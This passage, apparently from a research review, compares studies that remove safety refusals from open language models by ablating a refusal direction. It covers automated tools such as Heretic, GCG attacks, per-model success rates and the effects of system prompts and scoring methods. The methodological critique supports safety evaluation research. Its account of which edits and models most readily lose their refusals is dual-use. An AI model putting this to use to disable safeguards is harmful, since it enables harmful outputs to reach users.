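|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Preference optimisation | 0.0% | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Preference optimisation | 0.5% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Preference optimisation | 0.0% | 4.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | Fine-tuning | 7.0% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | Fine-tuning | 9.5% | 84.3% | 83.5% |
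| Qwen 72B | Fine-tuning | 8.5% | 78.0% | Not reported |

The edit succeeded on 36, 11 and 7 prompts for the three Llama 2 models, and on between 124 and 134 for the Qwen models. Llama 2 is labelled as trained with preference optimisation and Qwen with fine-tuning, so preference optimisation may protect a model where fine-tuning does not. However, the table has only one family under each label, so the gap could come from any other difference between Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen. The table omits Gemma and Llama 3, which share Llama 2's label.

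The gap between Qwen and Llama 2 also appears with GCG, an attack that does not use the refusal direction. GCG succeeds about 80% of the time on Qwen and about a third of the time on Llama 2. The system prompt accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the edited Llama 2 models reached success rates of 61% to 80%, while the Qwen models stayed at 75% to 79%.

### Eight models under one automated tool

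In his 2025 comparison, Young used the same automated tool, Heretic, on all the models for which he reports refusal rates. Heretic tries many versions of the directional edit on a model and searches for one that leaves few refusals and changes the model little. It measures the change as the KL divergence of the first token's probabilities on 100 harmless prompts. Young then counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts by matching phrases. He treats a KL divergence below 0.1 as excellent preservation and one above 1.0 as a significant shift.

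The table sorts the eight models by the labels in Young's list of models. The intervals reflect only random variation from sampling 100 prompts.

| Young's label | Model | Harmful prompts answered after the edit | 95% interval | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-only | Zephyr 7B β | 98% | 93.0–99.4 | 0.076 |
| SFT + RLHF | DeepSeek 7B | 84% | 75.6–89.9 | 0.043 |
| SFT + RLHF | Qwen3 8B | 75% | 65.7–82.5 | 0.210 |
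| SFT + RLHF | Yi-1.5 9B | 75% | 65.7–82.5 | 0.248 |
| SFT + RLHF | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 48.2–67.2 | 1.646 |
| SFT + RLHF + DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 66.8–83.3 | 0.056 |
| SFT + DPO | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84% | 75.6–89.9 | 0.317 |
| SFT + DPO | StableLM 2 12B | 46% | 36.6–55.7 | 1.605 |

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer, and StableLM comes from the British company Stability AI.

Young found a correlation of 0.87 between KL divergence and remaining refusals across the eight models, so the models the tool changed most also tended to keep the most refusals. He describes this as a trade-off between changing a model and removing its refusals. But a trade-off within a single model would produce a negative correlation, since a heavier edit should change the model more and leave fewer refusals.

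Qwen2.5 and StableLM 2 produce nearly all of this correlation. Their KL divergences are above 1.6, while no other model exceeds 0.32. Without them, the same calculation on Young's figures gives a correlation of about 0.31, which is weak evidence with only six models. A simpler description that fits the data is that the edit went badly on these two models and tolerably on the other six. The reason is unclear, and the training labels don't explain it, because one model is labelled SFT + RLHF and the other SFT + DPO.

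The percentages are also hard to rank because the tool changed each model by a different amount, as the KL column shows. Llama 3.1 still refused 24 prompts at a KL divergence of 0.056, while Mistral refused 16 at 0.317. A larger edit might have removed more of Llama's refusals. Only Zephyr, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 finished below 0.1, the limit Young later set for every model in his 2026 study.

KL divergence also does not fully measure the damage. On a set of school mathematics problems, the edited Yi-1.5 fell from 70.9% correct to 52.1%. The edited Mistral had a higher KL divergence but fell only from 48.5% to 48.4%. Two other tools left Yi's score within about 1.5 points of the original, so Yi's loss came from that particular edit, not from a general link between refusal and arithmetic.

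### The spread within each label

The four SFT + RLHF models range from 58% to 84% and average 73%. The two SFT + DPO models are at 46% and 84% and average 65%. The 8-point gap between the averages is small compared with the spreads of 26 and 38 points within the groups. Knowing that a model is labelled SFT + DPO would not help predict whether it behaves like Mistral or like StableLM.

One of the two conclusions Young draws about training from these results is that DPO alone leaves refusal easiest to remove. His only example is Zephyr, which had SFT before DPO and so belongs in the SFT + DPO group. With Zephyr included, that group would range from 46% to 98% and contain both the model that lost the most refusals and the model that lost the fewest. Young's results table gives only the refusals that remain after the edit, so it does not show how many of Zephyr's refusals the edit removed.

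He also concludes that training in several stages makes a model more resistant, and names Llama and Yi as the examples. He labels Yi inconsistently, but the choice of label makes little difference. If Yi counts as multi-stage, the two models in that group have 76% and 75%, and the three models left under SFT + RLHF average 72%. If it doesn't, Llama 3.1 is the only multi-stage model. Either way, the two most resistant models, Qwen2.5 and StableLM 2, have two-stage labels, and the only three-stage model is in the middle of the ranking. The multi-stage models are more resistant than Zephyr, but so is every other model.

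Chance could also change the order of models in the middle of the table. Each figure in the 2025 comparison comes from one run of the tool, and the search has a random component. In his 2026 study, Young repeated ten searches on two small Qwen models with a different random seed. Remaining refusal changed in all ten, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2, and he estimated the standard deviation between runs at 9.2 points. If the 2025 runs varied as much, the difference between two models would have a standard deviation of about 13 points from this variation alone. Chance could then easily explain the gap of 8 or 9 points between DeepSeek or Mistral and the three models at 75% or 76%, but not the 52-point gap between Zephyr and StableLM. The 2026 estimate is only a rough guide, since that study used a newer version of the tool and had a language model judge refusals on 972 prompts.

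### Twenty-four models and a narrower edit

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, studied 24 open models with 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. They work at Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model for authorised offensive security work. They aimed to remove only refusals about cybersecurity, so their design differs from the two earlier comparisons, which changes what "resistant" means.

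They computed a difference-in-means from cybersecurity prompts, using a harmless set that covered the same technical subjects as the harmful set but framed them as education or defence. This kind of topic matching failed for Petrov on Qwen 3.5 2B, but here it removed refusals in many models. In early trials, a general set of prompts had caused what they call a global safety collapse. They edited at most 30% of each model's layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream. They measured the drop in refusal rate, in percentage points, on 360 harmful prompts in six categories, and detected refusals with 31 text patterns.

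On average, refusals fell more for misinformation requests (22.3 points) than for cybercrime requests (15.5 points), even though the direction came from cybersecurity prompts. They fell least for copyright requests (8.2 points). Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in any model.

Hadetskyi and colleagues placed each model in one of three tiers by its largest fall in refusals, and concluded that safety-training method and architecture are the most reliable predictors. Young (2026) cites this finding in similar words. The table below sorts the models in Hadetskyi and colleagues' inventory by training label and shows each model's tier. "SFT + RL" means SFT followed by any form of reinforcement learning, and BOND, WARM and WARP are preference-training techniques from Google.

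| Training label | Developer | High susceptibility | Partial | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, alone or with a further method | Allen Institute for AI, Microsoft | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT + RL | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO + DPO | Meta | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| BOND + WARM + WARP | Google | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO | Alibaba | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| RLHF | Zhipu | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Undisclosed | Mistral AI | 0 | 0 | 2 |

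The DPO models had the largest median fall, about 30 points, with a range of 22 to 47. This agrees with Young's reading of Zephyr and is based on three models rather than one. But the three SFT + RL models are also all in the high tier, so DPO is not the only label whose models all lost refusals easily.

Hadetskyi and colleagues' summary of GRPO, the method they list for all six Qwen3 models, is harder to accept. They describe its effect as a consistently low fall of 5 to 8 points, but Qwen3 8B fell by 38.9 points, one of the largest falls in the study, and Qwen3 14B fell by 1.4. These two models share a developer, generation, label and dense architecture, yet the difference between them is larger than the difference between the DPO and GRPO medians. Google's models also vary widely, from a fall of about 48 points in Gemma 3 1B to about 13 in Gemma 3 27B.

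The deeper problem is that every training label except SFT + RL covers only one developer's models, once the Allen Institute's plain DPO is separated from Microsoft's variant. An apparent effect of GRPO in these data might therefore come from Alibaba's safety data, its chat template or the way its models phrase refusals. Some labels are also doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B is listed as PPO + DPO, but by Meta's own account it belongs with the DPO models.

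Whether a model is dense or mixture-of-experts predicts its tier even less well. In dense models, every token passes through the whole MLP of each layer, while mixture-of-experts models have many MLPs per layer and send each token through only a few. Of the 15 dense models, eight are in the high tier and three are resistant. Of the nine mixture-of-experts models, four are in the high tier and two are resistant. According to the appendix, the pattern is weaker and the two distributions overlap substantially, which fits these counts better than the abstract does.

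Size separates the tiers more clearly than architecture. Seven of the eight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters are in the high tier, compared with five of the 16 larger ones. The eighth small model, Qwen3 0.6B, did not refuse reliably before the edit, so its refusals had less room to fall. Hadetskyi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that susceptibility does not depend on size, citing exceptions such as Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI whose refusals fell by 22.8 points, and Mistral Large, a 123-billion-parameter model whose refusals did not fall.

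Size also makes the DPO result harder to interpret, because the three DPO models have 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are among the closest to them in size, are also in the high tier but have other training labels. The study has no large DPO model that could show whether the training method or the size matters more.

A "resistant" model in this study resisted one narrow edit. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusals from models such as Mistral Large, though across all subjects at once. They also suggest that a model may resist because it represents harmful concepts too crudely for a selective edit, rather than because it is robust. Their two Mistral models barely changed, while Young's tool removed most refusals from the much smaller Mistral 7B. These results don't conflict, since both the models and the edits differ.

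The choice of test prompts mattered as much as the choice of model. Hadetskyi and colleagues also tested the edited Kimi K2 on their own set of prompts. Its refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, but it still refused every request for explicit content and 75% of requests about violence. On the 360-prompt benchmark, its refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. The researchers found that edited models comply most with prompts resembling those used to extract the direction, which would explain the difference.

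Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B appear in both this study and Young's 2025 comparison, and the results agree. Both models are in the high tier here, and they answered 76% and 75% of harmful prompts, respectively, after Young's tool was applied. The studies disagree on Qwen3 8B's training label, which Young lists as SFT + RLHF and Hadetskyi and colleagues list as GRPO.

### The few results on Tülu

Tülu 3 would be a better test case than most models because its training data is public and it shares a base model with Llama 3.1 Instruct. Few researchers have published ablation or steering results for it, and none of the three comparisons above includes it.

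*The Alignment Veto* (2025) studies whether safety training hides cultural knowledge that a model has. In one experiment, the researchers took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after its DPO stage and ablated the refusal direction at each of its 32 layers in turn, with 20 test items per layer. Refusals fell by 80% to 100% depending on the layer, and disappeared completely only at layer 17.

In Tülu, ablating random directions at layer 17 also cut refusals, by 88% on average over five directions. Ablating the refusal direction cut them by only about 12 points more, or two or three items out of 20. Erasing a random direction should barely change a vector of thousands of numbers, so the refusals on these items may have been fragile, or the test may have been too coarse to isolate the role of the refusal direction. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Tülu's refusal depends on one direction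 in the way Arditi and colleagues describe.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment comparing the final Tülu 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to test whether a refusal direction works better when it comes from a model's own safety training data. They built one direction from each of seven safety datasets, using 128 examples whose reference answer refuses and 128 whose reference answer complies. They then subtracted each direction on harmful prompts and added it on harmless ones, at a single layer and a range of strengths. A language model judged the replies.

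Their measure, steerability, is the share of prompts on which the model switches to the intended behaviour at some tested strength without its reply breaking down. It excludes prompts on which the model already behaved as intended, and averages the results for removing and inducing refusal. A score of 1 means that steering worked on every remaining prompt.

| Source of the direction | In Tülu 3's training data | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
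|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of training | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |

Tülu scores higher with all seven datasets, by 0.03 to 0.135. The gap is small for most datasets, but always larger than the two printed margins of error added together. Because the two models share a base model, the difference must come from post-training. It can't be credited to a training label, since both models had SFT and then DPO. Tülu 3 had one more stage, RLVR, and Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B checkpoint from that stage by its scores on mathematics and instruction following. The models' safety data also differ in amount and content, and Meta has not released its own.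 Steerability averages both directions of steering, so the totals don't show whether Tülu's refusals are easier to remove or easier to induce.

The dataset used to derive the direction affects the score more than the model does. Tülu's scores run from 0.730 to 0.990 and Llama's from 0.667 to 0.960, and both ranges are several times the usual gap between the models. The scores only partly support Bodin and colleagues' conclusion that Tülu's own training data give stronger directions than outside data. HH-RLHF, which was not in Tülu's training mix, scores higher than two of the three datasets that were, and the CoCoNot examples left out of training do as well as the ones included. The same three datasets score highest in both models, although Llama is not known to have trained on any of them, so some datasets seem to give better directions whichever model they are used on.

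How easily refusal can be ablated may also depend on the wording of the refusals in the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links the two in a study of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct, a close relative of Tülu that the Allen Institute trained with the Tülu 3 recipe. When most refusals open with the same token, each training example pushes the model's activations in much the same way, and the resulting refusal signal lies close to a single direction. In controlled fine-tuning, ablation had a weaker effect when the openings were more varied. The labels in the three comparisons omit this difference, since two developers could both use SFT and DPO but train on differently worded refusals.

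## How system prompts, scoring and baselines change the results

Some differences between published figures come from the tests, not the models. The same edited model can answer 4% or 63% of harmful requests depending on the system prompt. Researchers can count many refusals or none in the same set of replies, depending on how they score them.

### The system prompt

Arditi and colleagues ran six edited models on HarmBench twice, once with each model's default system prompt and once without. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

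| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | +57.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | +54.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | +58.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | −4.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | −9.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | +1.2 |

With the system prompts, the Qwen models average 80.5% and the Llama 2 models 11.3%, a gap of 69 points. Without them, the averages are 76.3% and 67.9%, and the gap shrinks to 8 points. In that setting, Llama 2 leads by five points at the smallest size, but Qwen leads by 14 and 16 points at the two larger sizes. With 159 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 10 points, so some difference between the families probably remains.

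The jump probably occurs because the edit removes most of Llama 2's refusals and the system prompt brings many of them back. It seems unlikely that Llama 2 just refuses less without its system prompt, even when unedited. The chat templates that Arditi and colleagues list contain no system prompt, and the unedited models refused nearly everything in their JailbreakBench test. The researchers consider the test without a system prompt more relevant for open models, since anyone who can edit the weights can also leave the system prompt out.

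The GCG results for Llama 2 also come from runs with the default system prompts, so the model's resistance to that attack is not independent evidence that it is robust. The results also cover slightly different requests. They match those in *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, for all 200 of its standard requests, whereas Arditi and colleagues scored their own edit on the 159 in the test set. This makes little difference here, because GCG reaches 32.1% on Llama 2 7B with the 159 requests and 34.5% with all 200.

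The researchers first suspected the wording of the system prompts, since Llama 2's contains safety guidelines and Qwen's does not. When they gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, success fell from 79.2% to 75.5% on Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% on Qwen 14B. They regard this as no significant change, so the wording alone does not explain the gap between Llama 2 and Qwen.

Arditi and colleagues then ran the two edited 7B models with no system prompt, an empty one, and ten that asked in various ways for safe or ethical behaviour. Across these twelve settings, Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and Llama 2 7B averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. The researchers conclude that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system-level instructions, especially about safety, and leave the cause to future research.

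One possible cause is that their refusal directions come from prompts without a system prompt, though they did not test this. A safety instruction may lead Llama 2 to refuse through activations that those prompts never produced, and the model could still refuse that way after the direction is erased. Whatever the cause, a success rate for edited Llama 2 7B means little unless the system prompt is also reported.

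### What counts as a refusal

Researchers count refusals by searching for phrases, by asking a classifier model, or by having people read the replies. Phrase matching needs the fewest resources. Arditi and colleagues search for twelve phrases, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", anywhere in the reply, ignoring capitalisation. The list Young used in 2025 also includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so a reply that calls something illegal but then explains it counts as a refusal.

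Classifier models read the whole reply, but they judge different things. Llama Guard 2 judges whether a reply is unsafe, while HarmBench's classifier judges whether it carries out the harmful request. WildGuard, the main judge in Young's 2026 study, can label refusal and harmfulness separately, so a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama 3 70B explained that it is round, with no refusal phrase and nothing unsafe. On another request, the edited Qwen 72B opened with a standard refusal and then outlined what it had just declined to provide. Because of such cases, Arditi and colleagues used two scorers.

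In his 2025 comparison, Young checked his phrase list against a classifier trained to tell refusals from disclaimers, which are warnings attached to an attempted answer. He used 900 replies to a separate set of harmful prompts, with 150 replies from each of six edited models. Phrase matching counted 72.2% of the replies as non-refusals, and the classifier counted 95.7%.

| Edited model | Non-refusals by phrase matching | Non-refusals by classifier | Difference in points |
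|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| Zephyr 7B β | 85.3% | 97.3% | 12.0 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 79.3% | 99.3% | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 76.7% | 99.3% | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 55.3% | 84.7% | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0% | 100.0% | 50.0 |

The choice of scorer changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Qwen2.5 ranks last by phrase matching and first by the classifier, while Llama 3.1 drops from first to fifth. If the classifier is right, many of the 42 refusals that Qwen2.5 kept in Young's main results may have been answers with a warning attached, and its apparent resistance would mostly be due to those warnings. The classifier can also be wrong, and Young treats the check as a comparison of two imperfect methods.

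He also tried a stricter list without general safety words such as "illegal". It scored 96.8% of replies as non-refusals, close to the classifier's 95.7%, but the two methods mostly flagged different replies as refusals. The figures work out to about 29 replies flagged by the strict list and 39 by the classifier, with only 11 flagged by both.

Human labels are the natural standard for deciding between scorers, and researchers usually express agreement with them as Cohen's kappa,

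$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In his 2026 study, Young cites values against human labels of 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges. He had no people check his own results, and nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on edited models.

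Editing a model makes the disagreement worse. On replies from the ten unedited models in that study, keyword matching and WildGuard agreed 92% of the time, for a kappa of 0.73. On 40,824 replies from the 42 edited models, keywords flagged 39.9% as refusals and WildGuard 31.5%. They agreed on 71.7% of replies, and chance alone would have given 53.7%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.717 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.39.$$

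Young also cites an earlier finding that keyword counts on unmodified models stayed within 5.5 points of a GPT-4 judge's scores. A scorer that works well on the original model can therefore fail on the edited one.

Keyword matching sometimes overcounts refusals and sometimes undercounts them, so no fixed correction will repair old figures. In 2025, it found more refusals than the classifier did. But in an unreviewed report by a user of Heretic, Young's editing tool, keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a language model judge found more than 33. In 2026 Young predicted that keyword matching would undercount refusals, but it didn't. Its gap from WildGuard depended on how much of each reply was scored. Over the first 100 tokens, the average gap was half a point, but the gap for a single model averaged 7 points, in either direction. Over the whole reply, up to 512 tokens,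 keyword matching gave a refusal count 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's. The difference was 17.7 points for replies cut off at the 512-token limit, because long answers often end with warnings.

### Answers that make no sense

Phrase matching scores any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if it is empty, a repeated word or a string of symbols. In Marshall and colleagues' study, plain ablation reduced the recurrent model's replies to digits and fragments, which phrase matching would have counted as answered requests. HarmBench's classifier would count them as failures because they don't carry out the request. A very heavy edit can therefore score very well on phrase matching and poorly on the classifier.

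Broken replies seem to be rare when researchers limit how far the edit may change the model. In 2026, Young used an automatic check for empty, repetitive or unprintable replies. It flagged at most 0.6% of replies from any of his main edited models, nearly all of which he had selected with a KL divergence of 0.1 or less. This result doesn't cover his 2025 edits of Qwen2.5 7B and StableLM 2, which had divergences above 1.6.

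The divergence that Heretic limits is also a weak guarantee against damage, because it is measured only on the first token of the reply, and an edit can leave that token almost unchanged while damaging the rest. Across 56 edited models, Young found no correlation (−0.03) between this divergence and the change in scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Divergence measured over whole answers had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in scores.

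A fluent answer can be useless too. When asked for instructions for a weapon, the edited Gemma 7B wrote a confident recipe from household ingredients, which Llama Guard 2 rated safe. In Young's main 2026 comparison, HarmBench's classifier rated as harmful 75.1% of the replies that WildGuard did not class as refusals, so about a quarter were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Young also cites a study in which removing one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but made it only slightly more capable, with its score on a set of security tasks rising from 0.46 to 0.50.

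### What the model refused before the edit

Young (2025) reports that Zephyr refused 2 of 100 prompts after the edit but not how many it refused before, so the result is weak evidence of the edit's effect.

*HarmBench* estimates the baseline by sending its harmful requests directly to unedited models. It also ran GCG on those models. The table shows the results on the 159 standard test requests.

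| Unedited model | Harmful requests answered | Most it can have refused | Answered under GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 84.9% | 15.1% | 88.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.7% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.5% | 92.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 32.1% |

The refusal column is an upper limit because it also counts replies that tried to help and failed, or that contained nothing harmful. Zephyr refused at most about 15% of these requests, which fits how Tunstall and colleagues trained it. GCG raised the success rate by only 4 points on Zephyr, compared with 32 on Llama 2, 41 on Mistral and 72 on Qwen. Zephyr looks like the most vulnerable of the four when they are ranked by success under GCG because its success rate was already high without the attack.

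If Zephyr refused about as often on Young's prompts as on HarmBench's, Young's edit removed at most about 13 refusals per 100. For Mistral the limit would be about 39, from 55 refusals to 16. These figures are rough because the two studies used different prompts and scorers, and HarmBench tested an earlier Mistral 7B than the version 0.3 that Young edited. Young's prompts may also be easier to recognise as harmful, in which case Zephyr would have refused more of them. But until someone runs the unedited Zephyr on the same 100 prompts, the edited model's 98% is poor evidence that training with DPO makes refusal easy to remove.

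Young (2026) measured refusal both before and after editing, and the results for two models show how much the baseline matters. After the same type of difference-in-means edit, Mistral Small 2409 went from refusing 55.7% of harmful prompts to 32.8%, and OLMo 2 32B went from 83.2% to 33.5%. The final rates are nearly identical, but refusal fell by about 50 percentage points in OLMo 2 and about 23 in Mistral Small.

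Comparing how far refusal rates fall, instead of their final values, can also mislead, since a model that refuses 30% of requests cannot lose more than 30 points. This limit affects comparisons between ordinary chat models and models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models of both kinds on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with its own graders. Weight orthogonalisation cut refusals by 74.4% on average in the ordinary models and by 29.3% in the reasoning models. The reasoning models had refused less to begin with, so the smaller fall doesn't show that their refusals were harder to remove. Jailbreak-tuning, a fine-tuning attack, also cut refusals more in the ordinary models (62.3%) than in the reasoning models (45.3%).

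Young's alternative is the share of prompts refused by the original model that the edited model still refuses. This accounts for the original refusal rate but becomes unstable when that rate is low. Suppose the original Zephyr had also refused the two prompts that the edited version refused. If the original had refused 15 of the 100 prompts, the edited model would have kept 13% of the refusals. If the original had refused only 5, the edited model would have kept 40% and would look fairly resistant. With so few original refusals, one or two prompts can change the score substantially, so a fair test of Zephyr would need prompts that the original model reliably refuses.

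### How much could be chance

Young calculated the 95% intervals for his 2025 results with Wilson's formula. For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ prompts, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For Zephyr, $\hat p = 0.98$ and $n = 100$ give an interval from 93.0% to 99.4%. The interval is wider for rates near 50%, such as StableLM 2's.

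The uncertainty in a gap between two models combines the uncertainty in both rates. Treating the tests as independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}},$$

and a gap is larger than chance would usually produce if it exceeds 1.96 times this value. Two models near 75% need to be about 12 points apart. Young's eight models form 28 pairs, and by this test 17 of the gaps are larger than sampling error would explain. These 17 gaps split the models into three groups:

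- Zephyr, at 98%.
- DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5, between 75% and 84%.
- Qwen2.5 and StableLM 2, at 58% and 46%.

The order within each group could be chance. The middle group contains models that Young labels SFT + RLHF, SFT + DPO and SFT + RLHF + DPO, so this test doesn't support ranking those three recipes. The boundary below the middle group is also uncertain. With 28 comparisons, one or two would appear significant by chance even if all the models were equal. After a standard correction for this, Qwen2.5 no longer differs clearly from Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Yi-1.5.

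Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty, because a second run of Heretic on the same model can produce a different edit. Young measured this variation in 2026 by running each of ten combinations of model and editing method twice. If $d_i$ is the difference in remaining refusal between the two runs of combination $i$, the standard deviation of a single run is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}, \qquad n = 10.$$

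The 2 is there because the difference between two independent runs has twice the variance of a single run. The estimate of 9.2 points has a wide range, 6.4 to 16.1, because it comes from only ten pairs. The gap between two models can change with the seed. After an edit by ARA, a method that changes each weight matrix more broadly than removing one direction does, the two small Qwen models differed by 14.2 points with the first seed and not at all with the second.

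Adding the sampling error of a 100-prompt test raises the standard deviation of the gap between two edited models from about 13 points to about 14, so a gap must be roughly 28 points to stand out. Only seven of the 28 gaps between models in the 2025 comparison are that large. Six are between StableLM 2 and every other model except Qwen2.5, and three of those barely reach the threshold. The seventh is between Zephyr and Qwen2.5. Zephyr's lead over the middle group looked reliable when only sampling error was counted, but it falls below this threshold.

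The size of the run-to-run variation is also uncertain. Rates close to 0% or 100% can't vary much, so Young also tried a statistical model in which runs vary most near 50% and least at the extremes. Both statistical models fit his ten pairs about equally well. Under the second, using his method of converting to percentage points, only the gap between Zephyr and StableLM 2 passes. Both calculations assume that the 2026 estimate applies to the eight chat models of 2025.

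Young's 972 test prompts in 2026 cut the sampling error to about 1.5 points per model, but more prompts do not reduce the variation between runs. To reduce that, researchers would have to repeat the edit and average the results. Lowering the standard deviation of a gap from 13 points to 5 would take about seven runs of each model. Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure involves no random search, so this source of variation would not affect it, although they drew their 128 harmful prompts at random.

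Automated tools also introduce a bias that repeated runs do not remove. For each search in 2026, Young kept the edit with the fewest refusals on 100 prompts, subject to a limit on KL divergence. The winning edit was partly lucky on those prompts, so its score on them is likely to be too good. He therefore took his 2026 results from prompts that the search had never used. His 100 test prompts in 2025 came from the same public collection as his 2026 tuning prompts. If the 2025 search also used those test prompts for tuning, the lowest refusal counts in that study are probably somewhat too low.

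### When two figures are comparable

Arditi and colleagues' 79.2% for the first Qwen 7B and Young's 75% for Qwen3 8B aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different prompts, scorers and editing procedures. Young's 2026 study, which also compares older with newer releases, comes closest to a fair comparison. It used the same prompts, system prompt, reply length and judges for every model, and it measured the unedited models. But it lacks human labels, and it ran each edit of its large models only once.

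Two refusal figures can support a claim that one model resists the edit better than another only if the following hold:

- Both tests use the same harmful prompts, and neither edit was tuned on them.
- Both use the same system prompt, or report results with and without one.
- Both generate replies in the same way and stop them at the same length.
- The same scorer reads the same part of every reply, and people have checked a sample of its labels on edited models.
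- Each study gives the refusal rate before the edit, measured on the same prompts by the same scorer.
- Both edits stay within the same limit on damage to the model, measured over whole answers.
- The gap is larger than the sampling error and the variation between repeated runs together would explain.

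## Why the effective layer and token position differ between models

Two tests with the same prompts, scorer and baseline can still disagree if they take the refusal direction from different layers or token positions. A direction from the wrong layer or token can make a model look resistant. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models, and the direction they selected came from about a quarter of the way through the layers in one model and more than three-quarters of the way through in another.

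### Where the thirteen directions came from

The table shows the layer and token that Arditi and colleagues chose for each model. They number layers from 0, and depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Position counts back from the start of the reply, so −1 is the last token of the chat template. The last two columns give, for harmless prompts, the average refusal score with the direction added and the KL divergence with it erased.

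| Model | Label | Layer | Depth | Position | Score when added | KL when erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | Fine-tuning | 15 of 24 | 0.63 | −1 | 1.64 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | Fine-tuning | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | −1 | 1.11 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | Fine-tuning | 23 of 40 | 0.58 | −1 | 1.61 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 72B | Fine-tuning | 62 of 80 | 0.78 | −1 | 1.89 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | Fine-tuning | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | −5 | 1.97 | 0.046 |
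| Yi 34B | Fine-tuning | 37 of 60 | 0.62 | −1 | 1.87 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | Preference optimisation | 10 of 18 | 0.56 | −2 | 6.71 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 7B | Preference optimisation | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | −1 | 6.85 | 0.091 |
| Llama 2 7B | Preference optimisation | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | −1 | 5.94 | 0.073 |
| Llama 2 13B | Preference optimisation | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | −1 | 2.79 | 0.092 |
| Llama 2 70B | Preference optimisation | 21 of 80 | 0.26 | −1 | 5.19 | 0.036 |
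| Llama 3 8B | Preference optimisation | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | −5 | 7.68 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3 70B | Preference optimisation | 25 of 80 | 0.31 | −5 | 0.13 | 0.021 |

Nine of the 13 directions come from the last token of the template. In both Llama 3 models, the direction comes from the marker that closes the user's turn, four tokens earlier. Yi 6B's direction comes from the equivalent marker in its template, but Yi 34B uses the same template and its direction comes from the last token. The positions for the two Gemma models also differ, by one token. A shared developer and template therefore don't determine the position.

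The average depth is 0.62 for the six models labelled fine-tuning and 0.44 for the seven labelled preference optimisation. The data are too confounded to show that preference optimisation moves the refusal decision to an earlier layer.

### Why training labels don't explain the depth

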